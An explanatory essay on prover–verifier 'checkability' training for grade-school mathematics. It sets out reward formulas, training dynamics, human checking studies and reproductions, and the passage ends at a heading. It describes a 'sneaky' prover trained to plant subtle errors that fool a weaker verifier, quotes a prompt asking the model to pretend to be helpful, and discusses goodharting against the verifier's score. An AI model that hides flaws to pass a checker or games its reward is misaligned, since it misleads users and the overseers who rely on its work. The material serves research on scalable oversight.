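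GSM8K solutions also contain calculations in double angle brackets. In the original work, these brackets triggered a calculator that overrode the model's own arithmetic. OpenAI's provers still wrote the brackets but evidently had no calculator, since one sneaky solution has 45 + 90 = 110 inside them. The sneaky prover could therefore use simple arithmetic errors to get a wrong answer.

### Training the verifier

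Cobbe and colleagues had already trained verifiers on these problems, but used them to choose among a model's solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest. This worked even when the verifier was much smaller than the model writing the solutions, so they suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking the work thoroughly. Accuracy began to fall once they sampled more than 400 solutions per problem. They attributed this to the risk that a larger search turns up solutions that fool the verifier, which is the kind of solution a sneaky prover is trained to write.

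OpenAI's verifier learns by comparison. It reads two solutions to the same problem, a correct one $z^+$ and an incorrect one $z^-$, and gives each a score $V$, which can be any real number. Training minimises

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^{+})-V(x,z^{-})\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,z)^2\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The first term is small when the correct solution scores well above the incorrect one. If the correct solution scores 2 and the incorrect one 1, the term equals about 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it equals about 1.31. (The OpenAI paper omits the minus sign before this term, and minimising the loss as printed would train the verifier to prefer wrong solutions.)

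*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI had already used almost the same loss to train chatbots, with human labellers deciding which of two responses was better. Checkability training uses the answer key instead, so the reward includes no human judgement of clarity.

The first term depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every solution to a problem would leave it unchanged. That term alone therefore doesn't determine what a score of zero means. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, pulls scores towards zero. In preliminary experiments, an ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is computed on each solution separately, led to similar overall dynamics. The team chose the comparison loss for engineering convenience.

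### A fresh start every round

The team prompted the starting model with two worked examples and a new problem, then trained the first verifier on the model's solutions. The prompt assigned no role, so the wrong solutions in round 0 contained only ordinary mistakes.

In later rounds, solutions from the trained provers replace some of these. Each earlier round contributes an equal share, and each prover in the mixture supplies equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay the same, so a later verifier trains on a wider variety of errors but not for longer.

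The older solutions are meant to prevent a cycle in which the verifier learns to reject this round's tricks but stops rejecting those from the last round. Kim and Lee's decoupled game also keeps old solutions but doubles the weight with each round, so after three rounds of translator training the newest solutions make up 8/15 of the mixture and those from the starting model make up 1/15.

In OpenAI's procedure, both models return to their starting weights at the beginning of each round, and only the verifier's data mixture carries over. The prover in round 5 therefore starts with no practice at deception from the earlier rounds, but it trains against a verifier that has learned from the tricks that worked in round 1.

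This means a habit cannot build up in the weights from one round to the next, so any direct leakage from sneaky training to the helpful prover has to develop within a single round. Leakage could still pass between rounds indirectly, since the solutions of earlier sneaky provers shape the verifier, which shapes the next prover's reward. Likewise, if helpful provers get better from round to round, the cause must be the verifier's new data.

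Kirchner and colleagues discuss a weakness of the mixture. As training progresses, most correct solutions come from the helpful role and most incorrect ones from the sneaky role. If the two roles also write in different styles, the verifier can lower its loss by recognising the style instead of checking the mathematics. The roles therefore need to differ in correctness but be hard to tell apart by style.

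### The role prompts

Both role prompts introduce the model as ChatGPT and give it the task of helping a user learn about a grade-school mathematics problem. In both roles, the model must aim to maximise the user's understanding and put the numerical answer on a final line.

The helpful prompt contains nothing more and doesn't explicitly require the answer to be correct. Neither prompt mentions a verifier or a game, so the prover learns which solutions the verifier scores highly only through the reward.

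The sneaky prompt adds only the "dishonest mode" paragraph, which asks for a subtle flaw as a study aid. The paragraph also warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or the answer doesn't change, which is a fair description of the sneaky reward.

The paragraph's heading presents the task as dishonesty, but its explanation presents it as a service the user requested. Marks and colleagues' argument about the child in the school play implies that the request makes training less likely to produce a generally deceptive character. But the user in the prompt also wants the flaw to stay hidden, and the reward depends on a verifier that had no part in the request. The experiment did not compare different wordings, so it can't show which of these cues matters more.

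The two prompts in Kim and Lee's reproduction of this training differ much more than OpenAI's do. The helpful prompt tells the model to give a correct and clear solution, while the sneaky prompt openly calls for deception and includes the instruction to "Pretend you are being genuinely helpful." Having more text that distinguishes the roles may make it easier for a network to keep them separate, so any separation in that experiment might not appear with OpenAI's prompts.

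### Training the prover

For each problem, the prover is assigned the helpful or sneaky role with equal probability. The verifier, whose weights are now fixed, scores the prover's solutions.

The algorithm that adjusts the prover's weights is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from a 2017 paper of nearly the same name, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017). PPO first estimates an advantage $A$, which measures how much better a choice turned out than expected. For a language model, each choice is the next piece of text. Let $\rho$ be the probability of that choice under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. PPO then maximises the average of

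$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and a positive advantage, making a choice more than 1.2 times as probable brings no further gain, so a single batch can't change the model too drastically. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

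Clipping restricts each step, but many small steps can still take the model a long way from where it began. OpenAI's team therefore also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the form that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(z\mid x,\text{role})-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x,\text{role})}{\pi_0(z\mid x,\text{role})}\right],$$

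where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The penalty compares the trained prover with the starting model under the same prompt. If sneaky training made an unusual solution more probable under the helpful prompt, the helpful prover would incur a larger penalty. This discourages leakage, but only weakly, because the team kept the penalty small.

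### Two ways of combining correctness with convincingness

In the theory, fitting the assigned role takes priority over convincing the verifier. OpenAI tested two rewards that depend on the role and a third that ignores the role and is based only on the verifier's score.

Signed Relative Convincingness (SRC) compares solutions within a batch. From each score it subtracts the average score of the batch, which contains $b$ solutions written for the same problem under the same role prompt:

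$$V'(x,z_i)=V(x,z_i)-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}V(x,z_j).$$

The reward is then

$$R_{\text{SRC}}(z_i\mid x,\text{role})=\begin{cases}+V'(x,z_i) & \text{if } V'(x,z_i)>0 \text{ and } z_i \text{ fits the role},\\ -V'(x,z_i) & \text{if } V'(x,z_i)>0 \text{ and } z_i \text{ does not fit the role},\\ -1 & \text{if } V'(x,z_i)\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC) follows the theory more closely. It pays the verifier's score for any solution that fits the role and a fixed penalty for any that doesn't:

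$$R_{\text{CGC}}(z\mid x,\text{role})=\begin{cases}V(x,z) & \text{if } z \text{ fits the role},\\ -2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The team chose −2 because it lies below the verifier's scores in practice. SRC gave better training dynamics than CGC, but the comparison is not quite even because the team mainly tuned the share of each earlier round in the verifier's data, using SRC and one size of verifier, and reused the result for CGC.

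### The same four solutions under both prompts

Suppose the prover writes the same four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father under each prompt. The right answer is 45. The verifier's scores, invented for this example, average 0.5, and a wrong solution gets the highest score.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score after centring | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky |
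|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong, ends in 75 | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 2 |
| B: right, ends in 45 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| C: right, but hard to follow | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| D: wrong, ends in 36 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Solutions A and B earn opposite SRC rewards in the two roles. Each solution's text and verifier score are the same in both roles, so only the prompt indicates which reward applies. To do well in both roles, the network has to make what it writes depend on one paragraph of its input.

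Solutions C and D earn −1 in both roles because, under SRC, an unconvincing solution gets the same penalty whether it is right or wrong.

SRC therefore breaks the theory's first condition, that any solution fitting the role should earn more than any solution that doesn't. In the sneaky role, the right solution B earns −0.5 and the wrong solution D earns −1, even though D fits the role. Kirchner and colleagues chose this order to put convincingness ahead of fitting the role. CGC keeps the order the theory requires, since D earns −1 in the sneaky role and B earns −2.

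That order depends on the level of the scores, which the comparison part of the verifier's loss doesn't determine. If the verifier scored each of the four solutions three points lower, their SRC rewards wouldn't change, because centring removes the shift. But under CGC, solution C would get a reward of −3 in the helpful role, less than the −2 for either wrong solution. So CGC, unlike SRC, relies on the term that pulls the verifier's scores towards zero.

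SRC also targets highly convincing errors under the helpful prompt, the behaviour that leakage would produce, more specifically than CGC does. SRC gives solution A −1.5, the lowest reward in its column, and the penalty would grow if the verifier found A more convincing. CGC gives A −2, the same reward as the clumsy error D.

### What the rewards teach both roles at once

Adding the two rewards for each solution separates what the roles share from what distinguishes them. The OpenAI paper doesn't include this calculation, but it follows from the formulas. Under SRC, the helpful and sneaky rewards add to 0 for A and B, and to −2 for C and D. Under CGC, every solution fits exactly one role, so the sum is the verifier's score minus 2, which gives 0, −1, −2 and −3.

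Neither sum depends on whether the solution is correct. A change to the weights may make some solution more probable by the same amount under both prompts. As long as the two roles write similar solutions, training favours such a change only if the solution is convincing, whether or not it is correct. Correctness affects training only through weight changes that have different effects under the two prompts.

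Both rewards therefore push the network towards a shared skill of getting high scores from the verifier, which is the third candidate answer. They also push it to separate the roles, since a network that ignored the role prompt could never earn both the 1.5 for writing A in the sneaky role and the 0.5 for writing B in the helpful one. The reward formulas don't determine how the network combines the shared skill with the separation. It might learn one general style that scores well and use the role prompt only to choose between a right and a wrong answer, or it might learn a different way of writing for each role.

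The rewards also differ on problems that the prover can't solve. Suppose that it writes four wrong solutions under the helpful prompt, with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The average is 0.2, so the centred scores are 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, and the SRC rewards are −0.6, −0.2, −1 and −1. The two more convincing errors get higher rewards than the other two. Training would therefore move the helpful prover towards errors that are moderately convincing to the verifier, even without any influence from the sneaky role.

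This reverses only when an error scores more than one point above the batch average, as solution A did. Under CGC, all four errors receive −2, so the helpful prover gains nothing by making a wrong answer more persuasive. If a helpful prover trained with SRC writes persuasive wrong answers to hard problems, its own reward could be the cause, so showing leakage from the sneaky role would require separate evidence.

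### When a round ends

In the main SRC run, a round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The CGC run also required the sneaky prover to be correct less than 5% of the time. Other experiments ran for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps, and the team saw no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and those that didn't. The whole procedure ends when the sneaky prover can no longer find incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

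The stopping rule affects which helpful prover people evaluate. The team took its helpful solutions from the last checkpoint of each round, when the same weights had usually just learned to fool the verifier under the other prompt. If sneaky training harms the helpful role, the harm should be easiest to see around this point in the round. But attributing any harm to the sneaky role would require comparison with a prover trained only in the helpful role, which the procedure doesn't produce.

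### Rebuilding the procedure with open models

OpenAI did not disclose the exact sizes of its models. Kim and Lee rebuilt the procedure with public models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. Their prover has less than five times as many parameters as their verifier, a much smaller size gap than OpenAI's. Their prover is also a chat model, whereas OpenAI's had little post-training. Kim and Lee used 16,000 problems, half for each model.

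They gave the sneaky prover the correct answer because training was too slow without it. Also to speed up training, they divided the centred scores by their standard deviation. Scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 then have the same effect as 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the prover still receives a clear signal when the verifier gives solutions similar scores. In OpenAI's version, the smaller set of scores would produce rewards of at most 0.15 for above-average solutions and −1 for those below average.

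Kim and Lee also trained the verifier with cross-entropy and replaced PPO with a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. The algorithm samples several solutions to a problem, four in this case, and compares each solution's reward with the average of the other three.

For reinforcement learning, Kim and Lee used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. They set its rank to 1, the lowest possible, so the correction to each weight matrix is the product of two vectors. Both roles have to learn through this correction, which may leave less room for changes that affect only one of them. If the helpful and sneaky roles interfere in this reproduction, the low rank could be the cause as much as the shared weights, and they might not interfere to the same degree if the whole network were trained.

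## What the mathematics experiment found about accuracy and human checking

For comparison with checkability training, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover without a verifier or separate helpful and sneaky roles. A program checked the final number, and the team used PPO to reward correct answers. They kept the same small penalty for drifting from the starting model as in their other runs.

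The baseline became good at grade-school mathematics, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct. The reward depended only on the last line, so it did not encourage the model to keep the rest readable. At about 8,000 steps, solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy fell sharply.

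### The main human study

To measure how much this mattered to readers, the team asked 75 contractors to mark solutions as correct or incorrect. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The instructions told them to judge the whole solution, to be lenient about language, and to guess if time ran out. Nobody worked for more than four hours or learned which of their verdicts were right. The team excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. It collected 15,983 judgements, more than 200 per person.

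The solutions came from the starting model, from the baseline after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each test problem, the team took up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each source, and dropped problems that yielded only one kind. Contractors therefore saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, and guessing would have been right half the time. The team assigned solutions to contractors at random, so learning or tiredness should not have favoured any one source.

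One sample task asks for the total weight of a container of animals. The solution correctly reaches 260 pounds, but it includes the statement that the pink frog "is a green toad" and adds the weights in a long chain of half-finished sums. A contractor has 45 seconds to decide whether these oddities are errors. Most adults could solve the problem with unlimited time, so the time limit simulates the gap in ability between a person and a much stronger model.

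Contractors could reliably tell which of the starting model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate when checking the baseline model's solutions, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which are the ones readers most need to check.

### What the helpful prover gained

The helpful prover's accuracy rose over successive rounds of checkability training, and its solutions stayed coherent. Contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct.

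If legibility rose over the rounds and finished level with the starting model, it must have been lower in the early rounds. Checkability training therefore restored legibility that the prover had lost. The final prover was more legible than the early-round provers and the baseline, but not more legible than the starting model.

OpenAI's sample solutions to a problem about the ages of Aliya, Shawna and her father show how the writing changed. The starting model solves the problem in two short lines. The round 5 prover first restates Aliya's age, then quotes each relationship from the problem before using it. This makes the solution longer, but a reader can compare each line with the problem without remembering anything.

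These results also bear on leakage between the roles. About half of the helpful prover's solutions shown to contractors were incorrect. If sneaky training had made these errors much more persuasive from round to round, contractors should have had more trouble catching them, but their overall accuracy rose. This evidence is indirect because the reported average combines correct and incorrect solutions, so contractors might have become better at recognising correct solutions while missing more of the errors.

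### The size of the legibility tax

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the baseline, a difference called the legibility tax. The OpenAI paper plots the accuracies but does not state them in its text. Kim and Lee give them as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the baseline. According to OpenAI's plain-language account, the method achieves half of the baseline's improvement, which is consistent with Kim and Lee's figures if the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

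Kim and Lee found a larger tax when they rebuilt the procedure with small open models.

| Experiment | Starting model | After prover–verifier training | Trained only for correctness | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | about 40% (inferred) | about 60% | about 80% | about half |
| Kim and Lee | 9.6% | 22.3% | 57.0% | about a quarter |

Neither experiment isolates the accuracy lost by making solutions checkable, because the baseline has neither a verifier to convince nor a sneaky role sharing its weights, and neither comparison includes a prover trained only to be helpful. OpenAI's team also took the helpful prover from the last checkpoint of each round, after its accuracy had begun to fall, and suspects that weight sharing caused the fall. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from training one model to play both roles.

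Another possible cause is that the prover's solution has to serve as both its working and its explanation. A model that can write only what a weak checker can follow may lose methods it needs to reach the answer. Kirchner and colleagues therefore think they may have overestimated the tax, and suggest having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers.

Kim and Lee's solver and translator follow this plan. The translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, and the translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but the translator only has to copy an answer it has already seen. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They acknowledge that their ordinary prover might have done better if it could have reasoned privately before writing its solution.

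### The pilot study of sneaky solutions

The abstract of the OpenAI paper reports that, as training progresses, people become better at judging helpful solutions and worse at judging sneaky ones. The main study supports only the finding about helpful solutions. The finding about sneaky ones comes from an earlier pilot in which 10 contractors had one minute per solution.

Contractors in the pilot saw the rounds in order over about a month, starting with round 0. They labelled a comparatively high share of sneaky solutions correctly, but this share fell in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors may have learned or become tired. Learning would make later solutions easier to judge, so the true decline could be larger than measured. Tiredness could cause a decline even if the solutions became no harder to judge.

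The same pilot supplies two other results, which therefore have the same weakness.

| Finding about human readers | Study behind it |
|---|---|
| Training only for correctness makes solutions harder to judge | Main study |
| The helpful prover's solutions become easier to judge over rounds | Main study |
| The sneaky prover's solutions become harder to judge over rounds | Pilot |
| Solutions trained only for the verifier's score don't become easier to judge | Pilot |
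| A verifier as large as the prover leads to poor legibility | Pilot |

Fourth, the pilot found no significant change over three rounds in how accurately people judged solutions from a prover that had no roles and was rewarded only for a high verifier score. If a better study confirmed this, it would suggest that rewarding a prover for convincing a verifier is not enough to help human readers, and that the reward must also depend on correctness.

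### From many blunders to one flaw

The solutions themselves give some support to the claim that sneaky errors became subtler. In a sample from round 0, John finishes three exams in three hours, spending 45 minutes on one and twice as long on another. The sneaky solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. All three calculations are wrong, but the verifier gave the solution a high score.

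The error in a sample from round 3 is much harder to spot. Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the rooms correctly, explains why they have to buy whole gallons, and splits the cost evenly. Its only error is giving 1150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three and concludes that each person pays $100 instead of $75.

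Another high-scoring sample from round 3 does not follow the trend. It gives November 11 days, computes 28 − 11 as 14, and divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67. A few samples aren't enough to show how common either type was.

As a broader measure, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score small portions of each solution for validity. The lowest score in a sneaky solution stayed very low in every round, while the average score rose. Suppose a solution has eight portions, and GPT-4 gives each sound portion 1 and each flawed portion 0. Four flawed portions produce an average of 0.5 and one produces 0.875, but the minimum is 0 in both cases. We would expect this pattern if the flaws became fewer and more localised, but it could also arise if later solutions had the same number of flaws and more sound steps.

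The low minimum also means that GPT-4 could still find the flaw when it examined the solution piece by piece, even though the sneaky prover had learned to write errors that a far smaller model accepts.

### Testing the verifier on the helpful prover's mistakes

The team tested the verifier on sets of $n$ solutions to the same problem, half of them correct, and recorded how often the solution with the highest verifier score was correct. Keeping the share of correct solutions fixed prevented the verifier from looking better in later rounds simply because the helpful prover made fewer mistakes. Choosing at random would succeed half the time for any $n$. The test gets harder as $n$ grows because the set contains more incorrect solutions, and the verifier fails if any one of them gets the highest score. The team sampled up to 2,560 solutions to each test problem and used only problems with enough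 correct and incorrect solutions.

Later pairs of verifier and helpful prover did better on this test, meaning that the verifier scored the helpful prover's most convincing errors lower relative to its best correct solutions. This is some evidence against leakage that fools the verifier. But each verifier judged the helpful prover from its own round, so the improvement might come from a better verifier, solutions that are easier to tell apart, or both.

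### How large the verifier should be

Most of these results come from a verifier pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went similarly with verifiers that had up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It went wrong in different ways with verifiers outside this range.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and the provers became weak and their solutions hard to read. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with repeated promises to define "useful concepts" and concludes that he paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this limited may be unable to check the solutions at all.

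When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers' solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. The suggested reason is that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, training with a stronger verifier is not always better, even though larger verifiers were generally harder for separately trained sneaky provers to fool.

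These limits may not be fixed, because the team tuned its settings for only one size of verifier and acknowledges that poor settings might explain the failures at other sizes. The best size also depended on the reward. When the team rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute benefited most.

### Easy problems with known answers

Kirchner and colleagues used one dataset of fairly easy problems with standardised solutions. Grade-school mathematics also appears to be unusually well suited to checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that on some tasks, including grade-school mathematics and Sudoku, models are better at verifying answers than their success at solving would suggest. Results on these tasks may not apply to others, such as multiplying matrices, where checking saves less work.

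Checking may still work on harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on open-ended frontier problems and found that the share of steps they judged correctly in their own solutions was consistently higher than the share they got right. But those solutions contained ordinary mistakes, and a sneaky prover would choose mistakes that the checker tends to miss.

The training also needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on these problems will extend to problems without known answers, but they did not test this. The starting prover had also already seen some of the dataset's training problems. This narrower concern seems less serious, because training followed a similar course when the team began with models that had no extra mathematical training.

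### Does legibility to a small model carry over to people?

The main study found that training a model to write solutions that suit a small verifier also made those solutions easier for people to judge. Kim and Lee repeated the training but ran no human study. More recent work offers indirect evidence, comparing models and people as readers without training a prover against a verifier.

Some evidence supports using models as stand-ins for people. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates and three language models judge answers to 40 competition problems. When both groups saw the full solution, their agreement was 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call this high in their abstract, but at 0.50 a model and a student still reach different verdicts in many cases.

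Seeing a solution also helped the models judge answers, but it did not clearly help the students. Students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a solution and 80.9% with one, a difference too small to mean much with about 150 judgements in each condition. The models' accuracy rose from 55.0% without a solution to 84.8% with one. They could reach 85.0% without a solution if they reasoned before judging, so the written solution mainly helped readers who had not worked on the problem themselves. A small verifier or a contractor with 45 seconds has not done that work, but a careful human reviewer may have.

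Zhu and colleagues also found that ordinary training, without any sneaky role, can make errors more convincing. They examined wrong answers that the judging models had accepted on grade-school problems when shown only the answer. When the judges also saw the solution, they caught 71.7% of these errors from one model before it was trained on preferred responses, and 60.2% afterwards.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) also compared accuracy with legibility, but used weak models instead of human readers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, they gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 strong models, the more accurate ones tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39), and the most accurate ranked eleventh for usefulness. This resembles the result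 for OpenAI's baseline, although helping a reader continue correct reasoning is a different task from helping it detect an error.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) give the strongest reason to doubt that results from models transfer easily to people, in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*. They fine-tuned four small models on different styles of reasoning about questions of time, and asked 100 people to rate the same styles. Unedited reasoning from DeepSeek R1 gave the best results in three of the four models, but people rated it the least interpretable and the most tiring to read. Text generated by a simple algorithm had the best ratings but was among the worst for training. The reasoning that helps a model learn can therefore be very different from the kind that helps a person understand. However, the small model in checkability training has a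 different task, telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the people in this study rated clarity without having to catch any errors.

Changing how solutions are presented can also improve human checking, even if the prover's training stays the same. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports a controlled user study in which people verified reasoning faster and more accurately in interactive formats than in ordinary step-by-step text. OpenAI's contractors saw only plain text, so their results reflect both how the prover wrote and how its solutions were displayed.

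## Training runs: signs that the two roles interfere or separate

The clearest sign that the two roles interfere is that the helpful prover's accuracy rose for most of each round of OpenAI's training, then fell towards the end. Both roles became steadily more convincing to the verifier throughout the round. Kirchner and colleagues tentatively attribute the drop in accuracy to the two roles sharing weights.

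The timing fits that explanation. Helpful accuracy fell during the first few rounds, while the same weights were learning to write wrong solutions for the sneaky role. Those solutions eventually became convincing enough to end the round. But helpful accuracy might have fallen even without a sneaky role.

### How training one role can harm the other

A toy model with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, and invented values illustrates how such a fall could arise. The model gives a wrong answer with probability $\sigma(a)$ under the helpful prompt and $\sigma(a+b)$ under the sneaky prompt, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Here $a$ is a tendency to err that both roles share, and $b$ is an extra tendency that only the sneaky prompt adds. At the start $a=-2$ and $b=0$, so both roles are wrong 12% of the time.

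Suppose we train only the sneaky role until $a+b=2$, at which point it is wrong 88% of the time. The sum depends equally on $a$ and $b$, so each training step changes both by the same amount, and each rises by 2 in total. The helpful role is now wrong half the time, although no training example used its prompt.

Training the helpful role repairs this because its reward depends only on $a$ and pushes $a$ back down, but it also undoes part of the sneaky training. The table alternates between helpful and sneaky training.

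| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | Helpful role wrong | Sneaky role wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Train sneaky until $a+b=2$ | 0 | 2 | 50% | 88% |
| Train helpful until $a=-2$ | −2 | 2 | 12% | 50% |
| Train sneaky again | −1 | 3 | 27% | 88% |
| Train helpful again | −2 | 3 | 12% | 73% |
| Train sneaky a third time | −1.5 | 3.5 | 18% | 88% |

Each phase of sneaky training raises $a$ by half as much as the one before, because $b$ retains what the model learned earlier. The model approaches $a=-2$ and $b=4$, where the roles are as different as the training requires and the helpful role is unharmed.

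OpenAI trains both roles in the same run instead of alternating between them, so the correction acts all the time, but some interference can still appear. If each role's reward is the probability of an answer that fits it and both train at once, the helpful role's error rate rises from 12% to about 22% before falling again. This happens because a role pulls hardest on the weights when its answers are about evenly split between right and wrong. The sneaky role passes through this stage as it switches from mostly right to mostly wrong answers, and for a while its pull on $a$ is stronger than the helpful role's.

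If OpenAI's network behaved like this, the late fall would be temporary and longer rounds should show a recovery. The team would have ended its rounds while the harm was still visible. Resetting the weights each round would also make the harm recur, because it would erase the separation stored in $b$. OpenAI's fixed-length rounds looked much like the ones it stopped early, which is weak evidence against a quick recovery.

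The toy model does not distinguish between kinds of error in the helpful role. A rise in $a$ could mean worse arithmetic, which would make the helpful prover less accurate but no more deceptive, or a greater tendency to plant flaws, which would be leakage. To tell these apart, researchers could take the problems that a helpful prover solved midway through a round but got wrong at the end, and check whether the new errors are well hidden and the solutions score highly. Kirchner and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

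### The helpful reward as another possible cause

The fall might also be unrelated to the sneaky role. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem it can usually solve, and the verifier's scores for them average 0.8.

| Solution under the helpful prompt | Verifier's score | Score after centring | SRC reward | CGC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
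| Wrong but plausible | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Correct but terse | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Correct but disorganised | 0 | −0.8 | −1 | 0 |

SRC, the reward in OpenAI's main run, ranks the wrong solution above two of the three correct ones, while CGC, which puts correctness first, ranks it last. When the prover can write clear, correct solutions, SRC rewards those most. But on problems where it can't do so reliably, SRC may make the prover more convincing and less accurate.

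OpenAI trained one prover with a reward based only on the verifier's score. The team calls this set-up "goodharting", meaning the over-optimisation of an imperfect measure. Most of the prover's solutions ended up wrong, even though no prompt had asked for wrong answers and the reward did not depend on correctness. The team ended each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Later rounds generally took more steps to reach this point because the verifier had learned from the earlier failures.

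Unlike this prover, the helpful prover loses reward for its most convincing errors, so any drift should be weaker. Still, the result shows that training a prover to get high scores from a small verifier can lower accuracy even without a sneaky role. This favours the third candidate answer, a shared skill of getting high scores, over leakage as an explanation for at least part of the fall in accuracy.

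Kim and Lee saw the same pattern when they rebuilt the ordinary game. The helpful prover's accuracy started to decline after some number of steps, so the decline is not specific to OpenAI's models or to PPO. But the rebuilt game kept the sneaky role and closely followed the SRC reward, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

### Attacks by provers that are only sneaky

Weight sharing also makes it harder to tell whether the verifier became more robust. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find convincing wrong solutions. A more robust verifier would have this effect, but so would helpful training that keeps partly undoing the sneaky training in the shared weights. In the toy model, helpful training cuts the sneaky role's errors from 88% to 50%.

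To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that had no helpful role and tested them against verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of training. One new prover had the SRC reward, so it differed from the original sneaky prover mainly in not sharing weights with a helpful prover. A second had the CGC reward, and a third was rewarded only for the verifier's score.

The SRC and CGC attackers succeeded when at least 95% of their solutions were wrong and these wrong solutions scored, on average, as high as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. The score-only attacker succeeded when its accuracy fell below 20%.

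All three attackers generally needed more steps to succeed from round to round, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. After round 0, no attacker fooled verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute within the 8,000-step limit. The SRC and score-only attackers could still fool verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4.

These attackers had no helpful training that could weaken them, so the results show that the verifiers themselves became harder to fool. The results support only a limited form of soundness, because an attacker that fails within 8,000 steps might succeed with more, and the team acknowledges that its attacks are far from complete.

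Sharing one model between the two roles may also have slowed the original sneaky prover. In principle, one could test this by comparing how long a sneaky-only prover and a two-role prover take to fool the same verifier. But the later attacks required 95% of solutions to be wrong, and the main SRC run did not. The two-role prover also spent half of its training on helpful solutions, so a fair comparison would count only the sneaky ones.

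The team studied the sneaky prover without the helpful role and used its attacks to answer the question about the verifier. It did not study the helpful prover without the sneaky role, so the late fall in helpful accuracy remains unexplained.

The team also tested whether the sneaky role contributes anything to the verifier. They took verifiers that had learned only from the errors of the score-only prover and attacked them with SRC and CGC provers. The verifiers became more robust over the rounds in some cases but not in others. Errors from a prover rewarded only for the verifier's score seem to be an unreliable substitute for errors from one that must be wrong, though the team tuned the two kinds of training separately and tested only two verifier sizes.

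### Telling the roles apart by their text

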